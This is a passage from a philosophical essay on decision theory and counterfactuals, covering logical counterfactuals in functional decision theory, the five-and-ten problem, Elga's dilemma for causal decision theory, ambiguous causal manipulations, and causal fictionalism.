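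Soares's criterion, the pragmatic test and Wentworth's condition can disagree about whether two processes run the same algorithm. Suppose two teams independently write programs that behave identically in the prisoner's dilemma but whose code has nothing in common. Pragmatic FDT favours cooperation if the players can verify the match, and so does Soares's criterion if both programs reason their way to the same result. Wentworth's condition allows the programs to be treated as two separate agents, who defect. Three non-realists, each using a different test, could predict the game equally well and still give the players conflicting advice, so the arbitrariness does affect the advice here. With exact copies, all three approaches favour cooperation. Causal decision theorists still recommend defecting, though they can accept that the copies run the same algorithm.

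## What it means for a choice to have gone the other way

To compare cooperating with defecting, a copy has to work out what would follow from each. But if the copy is a deterministic program, it will perform only one of the two acts, and its code already determines which. The model's choice variable has two values, but only one of them corresponds to an event in the world. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, an essay by Chris Leong, gives a compact version of the problem for FDT, in which f is the agent's decision function and x is its situation. FDT requires the agent to assume that f(x) = b when in fact f(x) = a.

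### A robot that reads its own code

Taylor's 2020 essay on counterfactuals begins with a robot that studies physics and learns that it is a robot whose source code is a program called A. The robot believes it is free to do X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on the observations it had when it chose, and A returns X.

The robot remembers thinking that it could have done Y. If it was right, there is a possible world, with the same laws of physics, in which it does Y. In that world, A must return Y when given the same observations. But A is a fixed computation that returns X, so the robot is trying to imagine a world in which a mathematical fact is different. A statement about such a world is a *logical counterfactual*. Philosophers use the broader term "counterpossible" for any counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* addresses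 the problem that FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles and doesn't have one.

*Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”* suggests that "could" may only express ignorance, because the halting problem and related results imply that there is no general way to find out what an arbitrary decision algorithm will choose except to run it. But these results only rule out a method that works for every algorithm. They don't stop anyone from working out what one particular program does, as the robot did with A. Ignorance explains why Y seemed open beforehand, but not what the robot means if it still says, after running A, that it could have done Y.

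### No fact about the other act

One of Taylor's two answers is counterfactual non-realism, the view that nothing makes the robot's later statement true. There are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it gets. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so several actions are possible from its perspective. It can work out what follows from each and pick the one with the best guaranteed result.

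The conditionals here are *material*. "If I do Y, then Q" is false when the robot does Y and Q fails to happen, and true in every other case. So once the robot knows that it did X, every conditional that begins "if I did Y" is true, including "if I did Y, I became rich" and "if I did Y, I became poor". Taylor calls these conditionals ephemeral because they are informative only until the robot has had enough time to think.

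Something undetermined for the robot may also be determined for a programmer with a faster computer, who will then judge the conditionals differently. This makes it hard for one agent to say whether another chose well, and Taylor sees this relativism as the main problem with the view. The relativism would matter in ethics too. Hájek's *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* examines the principle that the right action is the one with the best consequences. An action that nobody performs has no consequences, so the principle has to be about the consequences the action *would* have had, and Hájek finds the assumption that there are such facts startling.

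### Five dollars or ten

The conditionals can also mislead an agent before it acts. Suppose a program that knows its own code may take either $5 or $10. It spends some time looking for a proof, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, of a sentence of the form

(take $5 → get $x) and (take $10 → get $y).

If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10. Since it gets whatever it takes, this looks foolproof.

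Now let P be the sentence "(take $5 → get $5) and (take $10 → get $0)".

1. Suppose the system proves P.
2. The program finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if the system proves P, then P is true. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, because it can describe the program's code.
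5. Löb's theorem states that a system that proves "if P is provable, then P" also proves P.
6. So the system proves P. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes $5.

The logic is valid, and P is true. But "take $10 → get $0" is true only because the program doesn't take the $10, and the program doesn't take the $10 because it has proved this conditional. Decision theorists call such a conditional a spurious counterfactual.

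Replacing proofs with ordinary probabilities doesn't help an agent that is certain of its own act. If it is sure that it will take $5, then

P(get $10 | take $10) = P(take $10 and get $10) / P(take $10) = 0/0,

which is undefined.

One repair is the "chicken rule", under which the program does the opposite as soon as it proves what it will do. If the system is consistent, the program then never finds such a proof. A commenter on Taylor's essay points out that the rule fails in a puzzle called Troll Bridge, where a similar proof leads an agent not to cross a bridge it could have crossed safely.

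Demski, replying to the same essay, thinks that material conditionals are the wrong way to express counterfactual non-realism. He cites the "happy dance problem". With made-up numbers, suppose an agent has a 50% chance of receiving money and is 90% sure that it would dance if it did. The sentence "if I receive money, I dance" is true in the 50% of cases without money and in the 45% with money and dancing, so given that sentence, the chance of money is 45/95, or about 47%. Given "if I receive money, I don't dance", the chance is 5/55, or about 9%. A policy of not dancing therefore seems to make the money much less likely, even though the dance would come after the money. Taylor answers that the agent has already seen the money when it decides whether to dance. Demski agrees that the problem then disappears, but it remains for agents that choose a whole policy in advance.

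His alternative is to treat conditional probability as basic, as Hájek has long argued, rather than define it as a ratio. The program can then be certain that it will take $5 and still believe that it gets $10 given that it takes $10. When it compares the two amounts, it takes the $10, so its certainty about taking $5 isn't self-fulfilling. Demski claims that a procedure similar to EDT could use this approach to avoid both this problem and Troll Bridge.

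A realist might object that such a belief about an act with probability zero is itself a counterfactual. Demski tests for this by asking whether a statement can be true or false regardless of whether its condition is met. He thinks that a conditional probability passes as non-realist, but that describing an agent as a function from observations to acts does not, because the function has a value even for observations the agent never makes. Taylor disagrees about the function, on the grounds that what a program returns for an input it never receives is a mathematical fact, and stating it doesn't require imagining that the program returns anything different from what it does return.

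### Different act, different code

Taylor's second answer is *policy-dependent source code*. When she wrote the essay, she had recently come to prefer it to counterfactual non-realism. One piece of source code can't produce two policies, so if the robot had done Y after reading its code, that code would have been some program other than A, say B, and the robot would have read "B". The original question was mistaken because it changed the robot's action while still assuming that the robot had read "A".

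If an agent would have had different code had it chosen differently, the imagined world contains no contradiction. Taylor adds that this view makes the chicken rule unnecessary. The proof that the program takes $5 relies on showing that A outputs $5, and an agent that thinks its code would have been different if it had taken $10 can't use that proof to conclude anything about taking $10. The drawback is that what an agent observes now can depend on what it would do later, whereas people usually assume that observations depend only on earlier acts.

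Demski doubts that this solves much. The programmers wrote A, so different code would contradict their history. Taylor accepts that they would have written B and that something earlier must therefore have been different, and so on back to different initial conditions, laws of physics or random events.

Demski also worries that the resulting worlds might be strange. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between going left for $10 and going right for $5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it must imagine a world in which its code goes right despite everything it has learned. In such a world, this repeated choice might hardly ever arise, and going right might usually pay $100. The robot would then go right for a reason unrelated to its actual situation.

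Demski sketches how this could become a habit. Suppose some programs go left except on about every Nth turn, and 10% of the worlds containing such programs are extremely rewarding. By about N = 10, at least one of these programs is probably in one of those worlds. As far as the robot knows, it can remain in that world only by copying that program, so it may never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. Demski admits that he is "playing fast and loose" with how such a robot would reason.

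Taylor replied that every approach has to imagine something odd here, and that the oddest option is to keep a perfect optimiser's code and suppose that it picks the smaller sum. A more natural conclusion is that a robot that goes right has some other goal or isn't an optimiser. Demski found the idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail. Another commenter suggested changing as little as possible by imagining a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor counted this as one version of her view. It resembles Schwarz's proposal that an agent should suppose it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act.

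### The cat-belling problem

Taylor returned to logical counterfactuals in October 2026 with *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, written as jessicata (2026). The title alludes to the fable of the mice who agree that someone should hang a bell on the cat, but none of them can. She criticizes the choice rule in the original FDT paper and exempts timeless and updateless decision theory.

*Functional Decision Theory* concedes that this rule has weaker philosophical foundations than its causal counterpart, but elsewhere calls the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Taylor argues that it is also philosophical. She also claims that the problem isn't well posed, that the counterfactuals FDT needs don't exist, and that FDT therefore can't be adequately formalised.

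She defines these counterfactuals using a consistent mathematical theory, such as Peano arithmetic. The theory must be strong enough to prove every true statement that a particular program halts on a particular input or returns a particular output. A *computational logical counterfactual* supposes something false about whether a program halts or what it returns. Suppositions that obviously imply one of these also count, so rephrasing doesn't avoid the problem.

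Suppose an agent's program returns "one box". The theory proves this, and it also proves that a program never returns two different outputs for the same input. If we add the assumption that the program returns "two boxes", we get a contradiction, from which ordinary logic lets us derive anything, including both that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. To block this, we have to remove something from the theory, such as the rule for executing the program's last line or a fact about addition that the program relies on. Different removals have different consequences, and the program doesn't determine which one we should make.

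Some false suppositions about programs don't lead to a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so we can consistently add the false claim that a program searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually find one. But this works only because the search never ends. An agent that reaches a decision has halted, so Peano arithmetic can prove what it decided, and supposing that it decided otherwise always leads to a contradiction.

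*Operationalizing FDT* tries to define an intervention on a logical variable, and illustrates it with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a rescuer will help a stranded traveller only after predicting that the traveller will pay later. If the traveller sets "Does my algorithm pay?" to yes, the payoff is 1,000 for the rescue minus 1 for the payment, or 999. If the traveller sets it to no, the payoff is 0. The only difficulty is saying what it means to "set" the answer.

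The pragmatic version of FDT in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* sets logical counterfactuals aside. But it still evaluates each decision rule by what it would be worth if the agent adopted it, and a deterministic agent adopts only one of these rules.

Demski made a different defence in his reply to MacAskill. He called the problem of logical counterfactuals so serious that it would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he doubted that any could. He thinks that because physics is mathematical, a counterfactual about a deterministic physical world is ultimately one about mathematics, and that CDT will eventually face the same problem.

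### Leaving the agent out of the model

transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, tells a story about a robot that launches pizzas across the asteroid belt and guarantees the shortest route. A pizza takes an hour to arrive, and the customer sues, claiming that another route would have taken 15 minutes. The robot answers that the other route would have taken six hours, and that since it never used that route, this is a matter of opinion.

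The customer has simulated both launches from a map of the asteroids and an initial velocity for the pizza. The shorter route takes 15 minutes and the longer one takes an hour. The robot objects that these simulations are incomplete, because a full simulation of the station would include the robot and its programming, and could never show a launch on the shorter route. The judge sides with the customer, because the delivery trade uses the simpler simulations for planning. A delivery robot that tries to plan with a full simulation sees only a simulated robot starting a simulation, and so on until the computer runs out of memory.

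The robot's logic makes the shorter route impossible, yet "15 minutes" seems like the right answer. The initial velocity is a free variable in the simpler model but is fixed in the fuller one. The answer isn't arbitrary, because the same calculations correctly predict the launches that do take place. A commenter on another of Leong's essays makes a similar point about prediction in general, that the consequences of an input can be worked out without knowing whether the input will ever occur.

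The simpler model works well in the pizza example because it omits only things that make no difference to the flight. It can leave out the robot's programming because the asteroids don't respond to it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to exactly the part of the agent that the simpler model omits, so the modeler has to decide how much of that part to include.

### Building a different past

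Leong thinks that people construct counterfactuals rather than discover them. In *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*, he distinguishes "raw reality", which contains one choice and one outcome, from "augmented reality", to which someone has added alternatives. His example is a student who reasons that the result of Friday's exam has been fixed since the beginning of time, so there is no point in studying. In raw reality, the result is fixed, but so is whether the student studies, which partly determines the result. In augmented reality, the student can compare studying and passing with going to the beach and failing. The student's mistake is to combine the fixed result from raw reality with the free choice from augmented reality.

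If counterfactuals are constructions, they needn't have the same past as the actual world. Leong argues that changing an agent's choice but nothing before it produces a world in which the kind of agent that goes left magically goes right at the last moment. Changing the past as well is more consistent, so the natural alternative to one-boxing with a full box is two-boxing with an empty one. This involves no backward causation, he says, because the person building the alternative works backwards from the choice, while causes inside the alternative still come before their effects.

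A two-boxer can accept that counterfactuals are constructions and still prefer to build them by keeping the past fixed and adding a small miracle at 8:00. Leong's case against this relies on consistency with physical law, and he admits that he doesn't have a complete theory. He also says that we avoid crazy counterfactuals because agents who use them do worse. He accepts that this is circular, since judging that they do worse means imagining how they would do in various possible worlds, which requires a view about which worlds are possible.

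Leong asked Taylor whether it counts as non-realism to say that social convention partly determines which counterfactuals are valid. She answered that convention determines what every word means. The view is realist as long as the convention gives counterfactuals truth conditions, so someone can think that people construct counterfactuals and also that some of them are true.

### Keeping both the laws and the past

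The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tries to avoid choosing between a miracle and a different past. He wants to say that if someone in a deterministic world had chosen differently, both the laws of nature would have held and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Schwarz's *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* explains how this is supposed to work.

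Suppose you could bet that the actual laws of nature are violated, and you decline. Let B be 1 if you bet, M be 1 if there is a violation, and W be 1 if you win. The causal model is

W = B × M,

and in fact B and M are both 0. To find out what would have happened if you had bet, set B to 1 and leave M at 0. The result is W = 0, so you would have lost and the laws would have held. A second model handles the past. Let C be 1 if the initial conditions are the actual ones, and suppose the bet is that they are not. Then

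W = B × (1 − C),

and setting B to 1 while C stays at 1 again gives W = 0.

In Gallow's theory, it doesn't follow that the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same if you had bet, although it seems to. That would be impossible in a deterministic world. The theory allows a model only if every combination of values for its variables is possible, and the actual laws and initial conditions together rule out B = 1. So no model contains B, M and C together, and the theory doesn't imply anything about the laws and the initial conditions jointly if you had bet.

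One of Schwarz's eleven doubts about this is that two correct partial models ought to fit together into a larger one. If someone built it, setting B to 1 would have to change the past, break a law of nature or describe an impossible situation. Other philosophers already defend each of these three views, which correspond quite closely to the robot's options. Policy-dependent source code changes the past, a hardware fault would be something like a miracle, and a logical counterfactual describes an impossible situation.

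He also describes a bet that pays $1 if the laws hold and loses $1 if they don't, and a similar bet on the initial conditions. Gallow's theory recommends accepting each bet but makes no recommendation about a single deal that combines them, even though the deal seems to be worth the same as the two bets together.

Gallow replied in the comments that accepting two bets separately doesn't always commit someone to a bet that both things happen. It can be reasonable to bet that a coin won't land heads, and reasonable to bet that it won't land tails, but not to bet that it will land neither way. That is true, but Schwarz's deal adds the two payments together instead of paying only if both things happen. In the coin example, the combined deal always pays out exactly once, and there is nothing unreasonable about accepting it.

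### Elga's dilemma

A different theory of counterfactuals might do better, but Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a very large class of decision theories can't give causal decision theorists everything they want. In these theories, the value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent performs it. EDT and the main versions of CDT all have this form, but differ in what supposing involves.

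Let D be the claim that certain deterministic laws hold without exception, which the agent thinks is more likely than not. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with those laws, guarantees that the agent raises a hand now. The agent might face either of two decisions:

- **Betting on the laws.** Raising the hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. The agent cares only about being right.
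- **Newcomb on the past.** The agent very much wants H to be true, which is worth M, and slightly prefers to keep the hand down, which is worth T.

Raising the hand seems obviously right in the first case. In the second, causal reasoning favours keeping it down, because nothing the agent does now affects 1900, and keeping it down is worth T more whether or not H is true. The same argument supports taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

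Now write down how probable each combination is on each supposition:

| | H and D | H but not D | D but not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing the hand goes up | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing the hand stays down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because, if the laws hold, the hand goes up exactly when H is true. In the first decision, raising the hand is right with probability a and keeping it down is right with probability d + f, so the obvious verdict requires a > d + f. In the second, raising the hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. For keeping it down to be better however large M is compared with T, a + b can't be greater than d. Putting these together gives

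a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a,

which is impossible.

An evidential decision theorist can avoid the problem by raising the hand in both cases. A causal decision theorist could say that the agent's act makes a difference to the laws or to the past. Alternatively, they could allow suppositions about impossible worlds, which puts a nonzero value in the table. Elga finds problems with each of these responses and says he wishes he didn't have to choose.

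He also mentions that an agent could suppose in different ways for different decisions, holding the laws fixed when betting on the laws and the past fixed when betting on the past. This fits Leong's idea that we construct counterfactuals for a purpose, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks there is a single fact about what would have happened. Elga points out, though, that it isn't clear what to do about decisions that mix the two cases. Schwarz's combined deal is one such decision, because it depends on both the laws and the initial conditions.

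### Two kinds of non-realism

A non-realist about counterfactuals can still be a realist about variables such as the robot's code and its act, since physical facts determine both. Conversely, the fish farmer could think it simply true that the fish would have weighed less on the old feed, and still accept that no physical fact determines m, the mean of the distribution their weights are drawn from.

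The two views sometimes support each other. In their exchange, Gallow and Schwarz agree that a causal model should contain only suitably natural variables, since gerrymandered ones would make things count as causes when they aren't. One of Schwarz's examples is "Xanthippe's widowing", an event defined so that it happens exactly when her husband Socrates dies. If the truth of a counterfactual depends on which variables are natural, then anyone who doubts that one set of variables is objectively more natural than the others also has reason to doubt that there is a single correct answer about what would have happened.

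Conversely, if nothing in the world corresponds to the act that the agent doesn't perform, then the choice variable's value for that act exists only in the model, even when physical facts fix the value for the act the agent does perform. A variable non-realist can accept this easily and use a small model in which both values are open. Taylor's contradiction arises only when the same model also includes the agent's full code and the rules for running it.

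But even if we call the choice variable a useful fiction, an agent still needs a way to choose which small model to use, and the problem of the $5 and the $10 remains unsolved. The program in that example had well-defined variables, reasoned without error from true statements about them, and still took the $5.

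## Which variables can be acted on

Causal decision theory (CDT) treats an act as an intervention, so it needs a choice variable that someone can set. A doctor can set a dose, but it isn't obvious how anyone could set a variable that refers to nothing. This seems to leave the non-realist with models that can predict outcomes but can't guide choices. The objection is serious, though it also applies to some real variables.

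### Ambiguous manipulation

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses total cholesterol to show that a real variable can be a poor target for an intervention. A laboratory can measure total cholesterol, and the physical state of the blood determines it. In the paper's example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which helps prevent it. Researchers who didn't know this might notice that people with high totals get more heart disease, and recommend diets that lower the total. But diets differ in how much LDL and HDL they remove, so experiments with different diets would give conflicting results.

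Suppose that each extra unit of LDL adds 2 to a risk score and each extra unit of HDL subtracts 1. Now raise total cholesterol by 10 units, of which a are LDL and 10 − a are HDL. The risk score changes by

2a − (10 − a) = 3a − 10.

The score rises by 20 if all ten units are LDL and falls by 10 if they are all HDL. Any change in between is possible, and so are changes outside that range if one kind can fall while the other rises. For example, a drug that added 20 units of LDL and removed 10 of HDL would also raise the total by 10, but it would raise the score by 50. So "the effect of raising total cholesterol by 10" has no single value. Spirtes and Scheines call the manipulation of a variable *ambiguous* when the variable's value does not determine the values of the underlying variables that have the effects.

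In their own version, each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and the total is medium when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 80% with high LDL and low HDL, and 10% with low LDL and high HDL. If 40% of people have high LDL and 20% have high HDL, independently, then about 61% of the people whose total happens to be medium will get heart disease. A doctor who learns that a patient's total is medium should therefore predict a 61% risk, but using a drug to make the total medium will produce a risk of either 80% or 10%, depending on the drug. A randomised trial of one drug would give a single figure, and the results wouldn't show that another drug could have the opposite effect.

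The general condition is that setting a high-level variable X to x has a well-defined effect on Y if every combination of underlying values that makes X equal x gives Y the same probabilities. If X is a function f of the low-level variables u, this means

P(Y | do(u)) = P(Y | do(u′)) whenever f(u) = f(u′) = x.

A variable can meet this condition for one effect and fail it for another. Spirtes and Scheines change their example so that the risk of heart disease is 10%, 30% or 80% when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, whatever the mix of HDL and LDL. Setting the total to medium now gives a 30% risk of heart disease however it is done. But HDL also causes a second disease, with a probability of 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high, so the effect on that disease of setting the total to medium is still ambiguous.

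Methods for inferring causes from data usually assume that this problem doesn't arise. In the original example, a method that makes this assumption concludes that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the second disease. That is wrong if the change comes from HDL, and Spirtes and Scheines say the method should output "can't tell".

A decision doesn't always require a single value for the effect. If every available way of lowering the total is better than leaving it alone, a patient can decide to lower it without knowing how much better. The ambiguity matters when one way helps and another harms.

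The condition also assumes that physical facts determine X, since X has to be a function of the underlying variables. The fish farmer's mean, m, is not a function of anything in the tank, so no list of physical states counts as "m = 850 g". But the farmer doesn't have to set m, only the feed, and uses m to predict how the feed will affect the fish. In a decision model, only the variable for the act has to be settable, and the variables that help to predict its results can be fictions. This answers much of the objection, but not for the choice variable itself.

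### Setting a choice to one box

Spirtes and Scheines don't discuss Newcomb's problem, but it can illustrate their test. Suppose a person disposed to take both boxes will choose at 8:00, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time examines that person at 7:00. "Set this person's choice to one box" describes at least two physical changes that end with the person taking one box. A small change in the brain at 7:59 could alter the decision without affecting anything the predictor saw. Months of persuasion before 7:00 could also turn the person into someone who takes one box, which the predictor would have noticed.

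| | Chance of a full box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No change, takes both boxes | 1% | $11,000 |
| Late change in the brain, takes one box | 1% | $10,000 |
| Earlier change of character, takes one box | 99% | $990,000 |

The effect on the transparent box is well defined because the person leaves its $1,000 behind in both cases, but the effect on the opaque box is not well defined.

In the cholesterol case, the remedy is to replace the total with separate variables for LDL and HDL. Several models of Newcomb's problem already do something similar, with separate variables for the act and the disposition. But a doctor can look up what a drug does to each kind of cholesterol, while a person in front of the boxes isn't offered a choice between a late change to the act and an early change to the disposition. One-boxers and two-boxers have long disagreed about which of these changes is more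 like making up one's mind.

A modeller could insist on a single number by giving the earlier change a weight of w. One-boxing would then be worth

w × $990,000 + (1 − w) × $10,000,

which is more than $11,000 whenever w is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, considers the general form of this idea. A high-level intervention becomes an instruction to bring about one of several low-level ones, and the modeller has to supply a probability for each. He notes that Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind the most influential framework for causal models, studied a simpler version and concluded that precise answers depend on ad hoc metaphysical assumptions. That seems right for w. Two people could agree about everything that happens in the brain, and when, and still give w different values.

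### Variables that only make a model deterministic

Beckers also objects to letting counterfactuals depend on variables that have no counterpart in the world, although Pearl's framework relies on such variables. He works with what he calls *realistic* causal models, in which each variable must stand for a property of the world that we understand and know to exist. We must also be able to conceive of an outside intervention that sets the model's main variables to any combination of values. He doesn't argue that every causal model should be realistic.

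Suppose that half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. Pearl's method adds an unobserved *response variable* with four values: the patient recovers only with the drug, only without it, either way, or neither way. The treatment and the response variable together determine the outcome, so the model is now deterministic. But different mixtures of patients fit the same figures. In one, half would recover either way and half neither way, so the drug affects no one. In another, half recover only with the drug and half only without it, so the drug affects everyone. For a patient who took the drug and recovered, the probability that they would have stayed ill without it is 0 in the first mixture and 1 in the second. No trial, however large, could tell the two mixtures apart.

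Pearl assumes that one such mixture is the true one, even if nobody can find out which. Beckers replies with a dilemma. If the response variable describes something real about a patient, such as their physiology, in some cases no suitable property exists. If it is only a label, a counterfactual that depends on it describes the modeller's notation and not the patient.

A small version of Beckers's argument shows how a suitable property could fail to exist. Take a system whose most detailed state is 1, 2 or 3, and whose output is the same number. Let Z record only whether the state is 1. When it isn't, the output could be 2 or 3, so Z alone doesn't determine it. To make the model deterministic again, we need another variable, W, that separates 2 from 3. But realistic variables can take any combination of values, so W would need at least two possible values even when the state is 1. That would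 split state 1 into finer states, which is impossible because it is already fully detailed. So no realistic W exists, even though the underlying system is deterministic. One could reply that the modeller should have used the detailed state from the start, but Beckers answers that this is no practical help without a criterion for choosing variables that doesn't beg the question.

The statistician A. P. Dawid rejected response variables in 2000. According to Beckers, Dawid held that they often have no realistic interpretation, and that counterfactuals are then meaningless. Anyone who treats them as real attributes assumes that a patient's response could be predicted without error, given enough measurements of the patient. Dawid's decision-theoretic alternative compares the probabilities of the outcomes under each available treatment, without using counterfactuals about how the same patient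 would have fared under the other one. In the drug example, the next patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without the drug, whichever mixture is the true one, so they can decide whether to take it without knowing the mixture.

To keep counterfactuals, Beckers treats a patient's outcome with the drug and their outcome without it as independent, once the model includes all the relevant causes. We then learn nothing from the patient's recovery about how they would have done untreated, so the probability that they would have stayed ill is one half. He credits Dawid with briefly suggesting the same assumption. He admits that the independence is an artefact of the representation, whose purpose is to make the artificial outcomes irrelevant.

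A non-realist who wants to use CDT could adopt Dawid's approach fairly easily. It needs only the probabilities of the outcomes under each act, so a two-boxer would not have to claim that some particular one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer. But the approach doesn't remove the ambiguity in the choice variable, because the late change and the earlier change lead to different probabilities.

Beckers's conditions are stricter. The banknotes satisfy them, and so does the act, provided that someone of any disposition could end up reaching for either option. The output of a fixed program doesn't, because an intervention could make the program return something else only by changing the program or interfering with the machine. So the conditions suit CDT much better than functional decision theory, though Beckers discusses neither. They also allow variables with no precise physical definition. He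 gives "inflation" and "civil war" as examples of concepts that can play causal roles although nobody has decided which microscopic states they cover. A variable can apparently be realistic in his sense without being fixed by the physical world.

### Causes from the agent's standpoint

The philosopher Huw Price doubts that any causal structure exists independently of agents for these variables to match. In *Causal Perspectivalism* (2005), he argues that causal concepts depend on the viewpoint of a deliberating agent, and that this better explains why causation seems to run from past to future.

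In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) develops a related view of Newcomb's problem, beginning with a fair coin. You may bet on heads to win $100 or on tails to win $50. A reliable source with a crystal ball says that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25 if you go by the coin's chances, but $1 and $49.50 if you go by the crystal ball. David Lewis, a prominent two-boxer, held that evidence of this kind should override the chances when people form their expectations, and Price sees no reason to treat causes differently.

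Price proposes that an outcome B depends causally on an act A if an expert agent, deciding whether to bring about A, would take P(B | A) to differ from P(B). In Newcomb's problem, if the choice is still evidence about the opaque box from the chooser's own point of view, then the content of the box depends causally on the choice, and CDT recommends taking one box. Two-boxers may keep the ordinary meaning of "cause", but he says that Newcomb's problem is then an exception to CDT and that the rational act is still to take one box.

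Price denies that this implies people should avoid smoking in the lesion case. He imagines assigning people at random to smoke or not. Those assigned not to smoke would have the lesion as often as everyone else, so the correlation between smoking and the lesion would disappear. He argues that a deliberating person should see their own act in much the same way. If they knew of some fact supposedly correlated with smoking, they could break the correlation by deciding not to smoke.

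Under the same test, Price recommends one box if the predictor has supernatural foresight and would still be right about random choices, but two if the predictor is more realistic and would "fail dismally" at predicting them. A random assignment resembles the late change in the brain, because nothing in the person's character at 7:00 would reveal it. So Price in effect interprets the ambiguous phrase "set my choice to one box" as the late change, and one-boxing wins only if the predictor can foresee that change.

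This view appeals to non-realists because CDT no longer requires a physical event that the agent sets from outside. The agent only has to judge which correlations would survive a free choice. Price mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock that treating one's own choice as uncaused is a kind of fiction, central to how people think of themselves as free. On that suggestion, the intervention is a useful fiction even if the choice variable refers to something real.

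Two-boxers can object that Price has changed the subject by redefining "cause". He answers that they must explain why causation in their sense should guide action, and he points out that Lewis himself considered the debate "hopelessly deadlocked". Price accepts that his view ties causation to free will, which is awkward if free will is an illusion. He also wonders whether someone who can see into both boxes and believes the story about the predictor can still think they have a choice.

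Other philosophers argue that causation depends less on agents. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* (Ismael 2023) traces its direction to thermodynamics. Because the universe had a low-entropy past, the present large-scale state of the world screens off correlations between interventions and earlier events, so influence spreads only into the future. Jason DeWitt argues that human concerns determine which causes people talk about, while the causal relation itself is objective. A non-realist about the choice variable could accept either view and treat the direction of the arrows as a physical fact, even where a node is a fiction. Among those who tie causation to agents, Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel use a physical model of an agent with a causal viewpoint to show that agents under the same constraints share the same perspective. If they are right, causal claims can depend on a standpoint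 without being a matter of personal taste.

### Being guided by a fiction

Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, addresses how someone could act on a causal model without believing it. He was once drawn to views like Price's but is now less persuaded by them, partly because it is unclear what it means for something to be "real from a perspective". He argues that the laws of physics don't determine what will happen at one place given only what happens at another, because something from elsewhere could always interfere. To guarantee a result, we would have to specify everything in a vast region of the past. For example, mosquito nets reduce malaria, but the laws permit many situations in which some outside process makes a net useless. People sensibly ignore these situations, though the laws give no reason to. Eagle concludes that causal models go beyond physics, and that we should treat them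 as useful fictions, without claiming that they are false.

An example about university admissions shows what the fiction contributes:

| | English | Spanish | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply mid-year | 0 of 15 admitted | 5 of 25 admitted | 12.5% |
| Apply in the main round | 6 of 135 admitted | 10 of 25 admitted | 10% |

Suppose an applicant values admission at 49 and rejection at 1 if she applies mid-year, and admission at 45 and rejection at 0 if she applies in the main round. Using the overall admission rates, the expected value of applying is 7 mid-year and 4.5 in the main round. But the main round has the higher admission rate in both departments. Mid-year has the higher overall rate only because most of its applicants choose Spanish, which is easier to get into.

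Under the version of CDT that Eagle uses, the applicant divides the possibilities by factors they can no longer influence, such as their department, and averages over them. Three quarters of all applicants choose English, so the chance of admission is 5% mid-year and about 13.3% in the main round. Applying mid-year is then worth 3.4 and waiting is worth 6, so the applicant should wait.

The division doesn't have to match the "real" causes. The applicant's beliefs are about departments and admissions, not causation, and the causal model only determines how to divide the possibilities. This answers the original objection, because the applicant doesn't have to set a fictional variable. They fill in a form, which is a physical act, and use the fiction to help decide which form. Dividing the possibilities by every physical fact would get in the way, because in a deterministic world each possibility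 would already include what the applicant was going to do, leaving no options to compare.

Eagle calls the appropriate attitude *guidance*. Someone guided by a model believes everything it implies about physical matters and undertakes to frame decisions with it. The fiction must therefore fit the observed frequencies and experimental results, and people who rely on it shouldn't do systematically worse in the long run, by their own standards, than they would have with an available rival.

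The long-run requirement causes trouble in Newcomb's problem, which Eagle doesn't discuss. Taken literally, it favours a model in which the content of the opaque box varies with the choice, because people guided by that model end up richer, at least if the predictor can detect which model a person relies on. Two-boxers will again want to compare people who face the same boxes. But that comparison assumes that the choice doesn't affect the boxes' contents, and the non-realist was relying on the long-run requirement to help decide whether to use a model with that assumption.

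## Whether a useful variable is thereby a real one

Eagle's conditions on a good fiction are so demanding that a realist may wonder why a variable that meets them should be called a fiction at all. Suppose a variable predicts well, summarizes many details in a few numbers, and is repeatedly arrived at by people working independently. The obvious explanation is that it refers to something real, and calling it a "useful fiction" then seems to understate its status.

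### A pattern in nine hundred dots

In the best-known version of this argument, *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether beliefs exist. He had earlier compared them to centres of gravity. Critics attacked the comparison from both sides, Peter Smith because he thought centres of gravity were obviously useful fictions, and Fred Dretske because he thought they were obviously real. Dennett points out that any number of mathematical points are just as well defined, including the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. A centre of gravity deserves more respect because scientists can use it.

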